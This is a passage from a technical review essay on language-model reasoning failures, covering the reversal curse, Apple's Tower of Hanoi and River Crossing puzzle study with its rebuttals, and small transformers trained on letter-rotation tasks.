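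When a prompt contains "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the attention mechanism can match the title in the question to the title in the statement, then copy the name beside it. This works whether the name or the title comes first in the statement.

A commenter on Berglund and colleagues' LessWrong post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, argued that a fact in the model's parameters is more like an entry in a look-up table. Each entry leads from one input to one output, so the entry that produces the title from "Uriah Hawthorne" can't answer a question that starts from the title. That question needs a second entry. Berglund and colleagues sketched how training could create only one of the two. When a model learns to predict B after A, training adjusts its representation of A to contain information about B. Adding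 information about A to the representation of B would not improve that prediction, so training may not add it.

### Learning from the prompt and learning by fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the dataset in its prompt. When the dataset was very large, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

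When tested on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The second result is worse than chance, since picking randomly from the four names offered would be right a quarter of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to give as answers, whatever the description. The right names had appeared only at the beginning of training sentences, so the model had not learned to give them as answers.

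This bias may also have lowered GPT-3's score, since guessing among 30 names would be right about 3 per cent of the time. But it does not explain the failure itself. In a small experiment with Llama, Berglund and colleagues found that a given name was no more likely after the right description than after a wrong one. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, countered the bias by also training a model to produce names from the dataset at random. The model still could not answer the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

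Lampinen and colleagues' other datasets gave less extreme results. On one with 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. Another had 69 pairs of statements, with a conclusion that follows from each pair. Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, but putting the statements in the prompt did much better.

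The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with invented words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning on it, the model could reverse some facts. The researchers suggest that it used related facts to infer the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it infer that eagles are birds. A model can't do this with the celebrities in Berglund and colleagues' test, because each has only one description and no connection to the others. The total failure on that test therefore overstates how badly a model would do with a fact related to others it has learned.

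The team also enlarged the training data by having a language model rephrase and reverse single sentences and draw conclusions that linked each document to the rest of the dataset. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data raised accuracy on the celebrities to about the level reached when the facts were in the prompt. The new sentences included the reversed facts themselves, so the training gave the model an ability it had lacked. This is still a practical remedy, because a model can write the extra sentences from the dataset alone.

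### Thinking before answering

Each new set of facts requires enlarging the data again. Chaudhry and colleagues instead tried to teach a model a general way of using what it had learned. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, gave it a few examples of useful written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

This worked well when the model could reach the answer by chaining several facts together. On some of these questions, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of invented facts not used in the reinforcement learning. A model trained on enlarged data for the first set did no better on the second set than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

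The celebrities were much harder, because the model had nothing to chain. In one successful case, the question described a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model went through the names it had learned, recalled who each person was (an architect, a hoverboard racer, the first person to walk on Mars), and rejected those who didn't match. Each step used a fact in the order the model had learned it, from name to description.

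The method worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than putting the facts in the prompt, and most single attempts failed. The model may never think of the right name, or may misremember the description when it does. It also had only 120 names to search, whereas no model could find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by going through everyone who has a mother, although real questions usually contain clues that narrow the search. Thinking therefore helped the model make better use of facts it already had, but did not give it a direct link from description to name.

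### What the training has to contain

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of training makes reversal possible. They call the first entity in a fact the source, such as Daphne Barrington's name in the example. They trained models to fill in missing words, which gave the models practice at predicting earlier parts of a sentence from later ones. One kind of model could use the text on both sides of a gap. The other worked from left to right, like most language models, but saw each sentence with a gap and then the complete sentence. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, but the test facts appeared in only one.

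| Accuracy on reversed questions | Model using both sides of a gap | Left-to-right model trained with gaps | When the source was never missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Removing "Daphne Barrington" from a sentence trains the model to find her name from the description, which is what the reversed question requires. Every model that wasn't trained this way failed the reversed question.

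The team then looked for signs that the successful models stored a fact in a form that works in both directions, but found none. The internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. Given the difference between two states, a simple classifier had trouble telling whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two separate facts. This suggests that the models stored a fact and its reverse as two entries and that training had supplied the missing one, although the test would not detect a more complicated link between them.

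Earlier remedies probably worked in the same way. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar phrases left intact. These models did much better on reversal tasks. They also did better on standard tests than models trained only forwards on the same data, though they processed twice as many words.

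*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a remedy that does not state the reversed facts. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. When the model learned only who each woman's husband was, it could not name any of the men's wives. Adding an identity bridge raised its accuracy at naming the wives to about 50 per cent.

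Whether the bridge helped depended on its wording. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did. From the second sentence and the original fact, the model learns that "Alice's husband" is named Bob and has a wife named Alice. It also learns that "Bob" is named Bob. Since the two share a name, it can infer that they share a wife. The training text never says that Bob's wife is Alice, so the model does have to infer it. But the added sentences give it practice at answering a question about a wife with Alice's name, which the original facts did not.

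Ma and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a one-layer network, using the same kind of margin as Lin and colleagues. After training on the original facts alone, Alice's margin over every other possible wife is exactly zero, so the network is no more likely to choose her than anyone else. With the bridge, the margin is positive. The proof assumes that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is a strong simplification. In practice, the Llama model often took a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob. It did best with single-token names, scoring nearly 100 per cent, but scored only 10 per cent with three-token names.

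*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) offers an explanation for why names matter. Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers from scratch on facts in which each person was a single symbol with its own vector. The training data stated facts about thousands of people in both directions and facts about other people in only one, which the models then had to reverse. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer and is 1 at best, was between 0.81 and 0.98. So a left-to-right transformer can learn reversal as a general rule. But the result may depend on the amount of training, because Coda-Forno and colleagues' ordinary left-to-right model stayed near zero on 1,000 artificial entities.

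When Wang and Sun gave the people names made of several tokens, ordinary training failed. They suggest that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name and when it is about to produce it, which is similar to the mismatch that Shi found in two-hop questions. They also suggest that similar names interfere with each other during training. For one layer of a simplified network, a training step changes the vector a, which represents one person, by

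Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

Here b represents another person in the same training step, α and β are the activations that produce the two vectors, η is the learning rate and L is the loss. The first term is what the model should learn about the first person. The second comes from what it is learning about the other person and grows as α and β overlap, which is likely when the two people share a surname.

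### Stored facts and recalled facts

These experiments use small sets of invented facts, so they can't show how often the problem affects real questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a model that gets a question wrong never stored the fact or stored it but can't recall it.

The models answered every question eight times. The score for a question q was

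g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A model has *encoded* a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text up to the answer. The model must answer without thinking first, so that it can't work it out. It *knows* the fact only if g(q) is above 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions. Two are direct questions, which follow the order in the Wikipedia article, and two are reversed.

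Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with it. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9 per cent on direct questions and 74 per cent on reversed ones. Thinking added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Across the models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts it had not encoded. This is good evidence that thinking helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

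Calderon and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary of the study for Google's research blog, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, not of missing knowledge.

That conclusion is too strong if it means that the models have stored a link in both directions. A multiple-choice question gives the model a list of names, so the model can recall what it knows about each one and pick the name that fits, using only facts in the original order. Gemini searched the same way for the free-diver, except that here the test supplies the candidates. The results also fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' account, in which a forward fact and its reverse are separate entries and many models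 have only the first. The Google study does establish that failing to give the answer to a reversed question does not show that a model lacks the fact.

### Whether the curse matters in practice

In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, a co-author wrote that the curse was "likely not a big deal in practice", because training data presents many facts in both directions. A commenter argued that nobody cares about Tom Cruise's mother in her own right, and that if people started asking about her, the reversed fact would appear in the training data and models would learn it. The co-author agreed about facts that people widely care about. But a model doing scientific research might need a recent or neglected finding that few documents mention, and those documents might all present it in the same order.

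The Google study largely supports the author's prediction for prominent facts. The 2-point gap when GPT-5 can think is too small to matter to most users, and even the 9-point gap is far from the total failure in the original experiment. GPT-4's score of 33 per cent does not show that the curse has since shrunk enormously, because the parents of celebrities are an extreme case, in that most text that mentions them is about their children.

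The prediction is less likely to hold for rare facts. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even trillions of tokens of training data do not remove the curse, because most facts appear rarely. In the Google study, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of those, compared with 84.6 per cent for the most-visited pages. Thinking narrowed this gap by less than half. These figures combine direct and reversed questions, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from reversal.

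Facts added by fine-tuning are the clearest exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much newer model than GPT-3, still failed completely on the reversed celebrity facts after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model on a staff list with the names first should not expect it to answer correctly when asked who runs the payroll department. The company would need to include each fact in both orders during fine-tuning, or put the list in the prompt.

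## The Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles

In most of the tests described so far, models had to use facts from memory, often without writing out their reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a failure under conditions that look much easier. The prompt contained all the information the models needed, and they could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models were given puzzles of increasing size, and their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

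The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the result as evidence that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching artificial general intelligence. Critics soon replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed longer answers than the models could give. Apple's researchers responded to these objections in a later version of their paper.

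### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move eight discs, the solver has to move the top seven out of the way, move the largest, and then move the seven back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n discs.

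In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They compared these with versions that answer more directly, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program carried out the listed moves, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position. The solution didn't have to be the shortest one.

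On the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than the other models. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it was far below its token limit.

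### Crossings that nobody could make

In River Crossing puzzles with more than three pairs, the boat held three people. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that such a boat cannot get six or more pairs across. The checking program scored every attempt at these unsolvable puzzles zero, and would have done so even if a model had correctly replied that there was no solution. Lawsen wrote that models had been marked down for giving that reply, but gave no examples.

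Apple's later version leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs, saying that they need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the puzzle. It does not plainly say that the original puzzles were impossible. But Shojaee and colleagues also reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. The first illegal move came as early as the fourth crossing. In one example with two pairs, Claude rejected several safe moves as violations and then accepted an unsafe one.

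This is a good reply. The puzzle with three pairs has a very short solution, so neither impossibility nor a lack of space can explain the failure. However, it does not show that reasoning models in general had this limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. A boat for two can carry up to three pairs across, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat or the four-person boat, even when the latter had to carry 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

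The success with 100 pairs required almost no planning, because the boat held four people. Two pairs can row across and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings, and every actor is always with their own agent. Five pairs in a boat for three are much harder, because very few sequences of moves are safe. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore both poor measures of difficulty. Apple's researchers also noticed that models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing. They suggested that training data from the web contains few examples of the larger crossing puzzles.

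### Whether the answer fits in the reply

Lawsen's other main objection was that a model runs out of room to list all the moves in a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At about 10 tokens per move, the list for n discs takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. With 12 discs this is about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit of 64,000 but leaves only about 23,000 for reasoning. With 13 discs it is about 82,000, so no model could have passed. Apple has since removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

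The token limit does not explain the collapse at seven or eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's comment at first appeared to explain it because the original calculation assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move, which would use up the available tokens at about seven discs. Lawsen replaced the formula after other people pointed out that models don't do this. The original text also gave the length of a move as five tokens, although the formula used ten. In the corrected comment, Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before they reached the limit.

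Lawsen then argued that the models had chosen to stop. In an informal replication on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by giving six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs and looking for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in 73 per cent of its failures and DeepSeek-R1 in 66 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These percentages are rough because the researchers used a language model to find the remarks. When they compared a panel of such models with human judges, the panel's false-positive and false-negative rates were each about 20 per cent.

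Igbinedion and colleagues tested whether a model that gives up would have succeeded if it had kept going. They fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no remarks about giving up. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of discs and tested it on odd ones. With seven discs, the rate of these remarks fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but the model solved two of 30 puzzles, up from one. With five discs, its accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. This model did have a habit of giving up, but that was not the main reason it failed on the larger puzzles.

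The study also has a problem with answer length. Igbinedion and colleagues wrote that even the answer for 12 discs fits within every model's limit. But they estimated that each move takes the Claude models about 25 tokens in the format they used, so the full answer would take about 102,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000. For most of the other models, the answer takes about 53,000 of the 60,000 to 65,000 tokens available. Near-zero scores at 12 discs are therefore weak evidence about what these models can do.

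Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position where the previous reply ended. No single reply had to be long, but the model still failed consistently at about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, beginning to struggle at four discs. They often made legal moves that shifted discs back and forth without getting closer to a solution. The researchers concluded that the failures came partly from limits in the model's reasoning.

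### How small errors add up

Splitting the answer into short replies leaves another difficulty in place, which is that every move still has to be right. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer for n discs is

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | Perfect answers at 99.9% accuracy per move | Perfect answers at 99% accuracy per move |
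|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | under 0.01% |

A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right would therefore seem to collapse at about eight discs, even though its reasoning does not change at that size. In Apple's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds under this formula to an accuracy of about 99.3 per cent per move.

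Shojaee and colleagues considered a related objection, that the collapse came from the randomness with which models normally choose each token. They reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. This is good evidence that randomness was not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so the test does not rule out accumulated errors as the cause.

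They also point out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. This shows that the models did not fail because they ran out of tokens. We would also expect roughly this pattern from a model that makes an error every 50 or 100 moves.

Some of Apple's other findings are harder to explain with a fixed error rate. With 12 discs, Claude's first error came before move 50, while with 10 discs it got past move 100. A fixed error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both. Claude also solved nearly all puzzles with five discs, but a model that made an error every 50 moves on average would solve only about half of them. So the models seem to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

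Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that does not involve a collapse of reasoning. They suggest that the attention mechanism is slightly imprecise each time it looks up earlier tokens. In a long, repetitive task, the same few tokens appear over and over, so these small errors tend to push in the same direction and accumulate. Once the total passes a threshold, the model chooses a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

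accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

This produces a much steeper fall than independent errors do. Suppose a model solves 99 per cent of puzzles at one size, and each extra disc doubles the length of the task. With independent errors, it would solve 98, 96 and 92 per cent at the next three sizes. With Raju and Netrapalli's formula, it would solve 68, 25 and 7 per cent. The score can therefore drop suddenly even if the underlying cause grows smoothly.

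In tests on eight kinds of task, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the formula fitted most of the results well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses other puzzles to support a similar account, in which the model's attention tracks the current position less accurately as the reasoning gets longer. On either account, a model can have a correct method for solving the puzzle and still fail to carry out a long solution. Failures on River Crossing with three pairs need a different explanation, because the solution takes only 11 moves, which leaves little time for errors to accumulate.

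### Giving the model the method

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also gave the models a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising, since carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one.

Critics suggested that the models already knew the method, in which case including it would make no difference. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought would be less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each possible move and goes back whenever it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the experiment doesn't separate following a method from discovering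 one. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative. It suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps, which is also what we would expect if errors accumulated.

Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote programs for 15 discs with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to a student using software in an exam on integration.

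They are right that this could be a spurious success, since a model can recite a famous program without understanding it. But if the models knew the program, their failure to list 255 moves is not evidence that they had no general method. The exam comparison also works against Apple. A teacher who wanted to know whether a student understood integration would not set a problem with 255 steps and give no marks for an answer with one mistake. Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but added that people invented computers to do such tedious work.

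### A million moves without an error

If errors accumulate, a system that corrects them along the way should get much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built such a system, which solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs by making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Each request asked for a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system then passed this position to the next request. No request contained the history of the puzzle, so the model had no long text in which to lose track.

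For each move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the team had found that these were more often wrong. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per move would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle without voting. If each move had to win by three votes, the model would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of making no errors. This assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, although one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

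Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of discs increased. This suggests that the higher error rates on larger puzzles in Apple's tests came from working through one long text rather than from the puzzle's size. The evidence is indirect because Apple tested different models, and Meyerson and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a strategy for every move.

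Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split up the puzzle, but they didn't use voting to correct errors, and Gemini failed at about eight discs. Splitting up a task is therefore not enough by itself. The 20-disc result shows that a model that can do every step of a long task can still fail completely when it has to do the whole task in one reply. It does not show that a model could plan the whole solution alone, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work.

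### Which failures were real

Apple's scores of zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs were spurious because those puzzles had no solution. Any zeros on the Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more discs were also spurious because the full answer could not fit within the models' output limit. These puzzles made the collapse in accuracy look more extensive than it was, but excluding them does not change the puzzle size at which it began.

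The failure to list a correct solution for about eight discs was real for the models of early 2025. They had enough tokens, and a stronger model failed at about the same size when another team asked for the moves a few at a time. The failure with three pairs in River Crossing was also real for the models that Apple tested, and it is more serious because the solution is too short for its length to explain the failure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's results from the same summer suggest that the River Crossing failure was a weakness of particular models.

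Apple's argument is weakest where it infers a fundamental barrier from these failures. When an answer counts only if hundreds of moves are all correct, a model that has a method but occasionally slips can get the same score as a model with no method. Apple's researchers could reasonably answer that reliable execution is part of reasoning, and that it matters to anyone who needs a thousand exact steps. But the error rate per move would then be a better measure than the share of perfect answers, because it shows how far a model is from success.

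### Newer models on the same puzzles

Later models do better, though the improvement in the Tower of Hanoi is modest in the tests so far. Igbinedion and colleagues report these results:

| Discs | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| 7 | 60% | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| 8 | 29% | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 16% | 22% |

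The figures are best treated as approximate, because each model had 30 puzzles of each size, and no whole number out of 30 gives exactly 74 or 41 per cent. Even so, they show accuracy falling steadily rather than suddenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about two in five puzzles with eight discs, where Apple had reported a complete collapse for the same model. The two teams used different prompts and move formats, which may explain some of the gap.

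In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did well at every level, while the other models often failed from the second level onwards. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro solved Checker Jumping at higher levels than the other models, but every model failed at the highest levels.

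Utsho and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of brittle reasoning that does not scale. But they count any reply that does not give a complete answer within the token limit as a "collapse", and they did not raise the limit for harder puzzles. Some of the failures at the highest levels may therefore have the same cause as those Apple removed. This could be why GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi despite doing well on other puzzles, though it may also have made a mistake. Both studies tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether today's best models can list all 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error.

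## Small transformers trained from scratch as evidence about large models

The puzzle tests at least used the commercial models the researchers wanted to draw conclusions about. In many other studies of reasoning, researchers train a small transformer on synthetic data, and some then cite its failures as evidence of the limits of large language models.

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch have more control than any test of a commercial model allows. They generate every training example, so they know which facts and combinations the model has seen, and they can change one feature of the data and retrain the model. In exchange, they give up scale and variety. Many of these studies also depart from the usual training objective by training the model to predict only the answer instead of every token.

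### Two operations on four letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that writes out its steps is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. They trained models from scratch on four-letter strings (26⁴ = 456,976 in total) and two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from Z to A. Shifting moves each letter one place to the left and the first letter to the end. Rotating HUSP gives UHFC, and shifting that gives HFCU. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer, as a very simple chain of thought.

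The default model had four layers and about 68,000 parameters, by the paper's latest count. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has more than 20 million times as many parameters.

The team varied the task, length and format between training and test. When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, the model got everything right. A model trained only to rotate and then shift never got the whole chain right when told to rotate twice. Given HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC but then shifted that string instead of rotating it back to HUSP. Even after training on three of the four possible pairs, the model gave the right answer in only 0.01 per cent of cases, though it wrote the middle string correctly every time.

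In another test, a model trained to rotate and then shift was told to shift and then rotate. Its final answers were all right, but every intermediate string was wrong. The model had kept to the order it was trained on, and the answers were right because the two operations give the same result in either order. When the team added a third operation for which the order matters, accuracy on this kind of test fell to zero.

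The other changes were just as damaging. A model trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet failed on strings from the second half. A model trained on four-letter strings never got strings of two, three, five or six letters right, and sometimes gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question. A model trained on two-step problems could not solve problems with one or three steps. Adding, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy, and adding them lowered it most.

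Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage", a form of pattern matching that fails outside the training data. They wrote that the same principles extend to large pretrained models. A notice from their university, Fulton Schools' *AI's not 'reasoning' at all*, presented the work as a finding about large language models in general.

### What the model had no chance to learn

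The model could fit its training data without learning the general rule. In the three pairs it saw, a shift always followed an initial rotation, so "after an initial rotation, shift" fitted the data as well as "follow the instructions". A model trained on only one pair could fit the data without using the instructions at all. Likewise, a set of four-letter strings contains no evidence that strings can have other lengths.

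Some of the team's own results support this reading. The model handled new lengths better when they grouped the training text so that its effective length varied. It also quickly learned a new pair of operations with further training in which the share of new examples was only about 0.015 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call such training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. But a model that could already carry out both operations, and lacked only examples showing that they combine freely, would also learn the pair this quickly.

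The test with new letters is even harder to apply to large models, because every letter appears many times in a pretrained language model's training data. A person who had practised with only half of an unfamiliar alphabet would also struggle with the other half. Some of the format changes may also remove information the answer requires, such as one of the four letters. Changes to parts of the question that did not name letters or operations rarely affected the results.

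The paper supports its argument with a theorem. In the latest version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here R_test is the expected loss on the test questions, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the distance between the training and test questions, from 0 to 1. The theorem puts a ceiling on the loss, so it guarantees good results when the two sets are similar but doesn't imply bad results when they differ. If they have nothing in common, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is above 2B, which is higher than any possible loss. The proof also uses nothing specific to chains of thought, and the same ceiling would apply to a perfect reasoner.

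### The critics and the larger models

Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objected that the model was far too small. He put it at about 600,000 parameters, a figure that may include the table of vectors for its vocabulary. He doubted that the results would hold for models with a billion parameters or more. He also argued that the letter tasks involve computation rather than reasoning, because the model follows a fixed procedure and never has to choose between approaches. Reasoning models write in ordinary language and often change direction, with remarks such as "wait". He also complained that the researchers compared the model with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also do worse on unfamiliar problems.

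The last complaint is the weakest here, since most people who had learned to rotate letters could rotate them twice. But they would rely on years of experience following instructions in other settings, which Zhao and colleagues' model lacked.

The latest version of the paper answers the objection about size. The team trained models of two designs, ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and found the same pattern of failure in all of them. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter tasks.

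| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| At least one unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| Noise in 5% of the question | 32% | 10% |

So Goedecke was wrong to expect that size alone would change the result. But the models used in this defence still had the narrow training that caused the difficulty. Each went through 24,000 training steps of 128 examples, or about 3.1 million examples of a single task. The table shows what a model does after that much practice at one pattern, which may be very different from what it could do before. A more direct test would explain the two operations in words to the original Qwen model and ask it to apply one of them twice.

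The paper opens with an error by a commercial model, Google's Gemini, which worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. This shows that fluent steps can lead to a conclusion that contradicts them, and the paper's advice to check such answers in medicine or law is sensible. But it is only one example, and the experiments with letters do not measure how often large models make such errors.

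### An ability that appears late

Two-hop questions allow a better comparison, because researchers have tested both small and large models on them. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on a network of invented facts, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reused the design. The training data include every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples use only 95 per cent of the facts.

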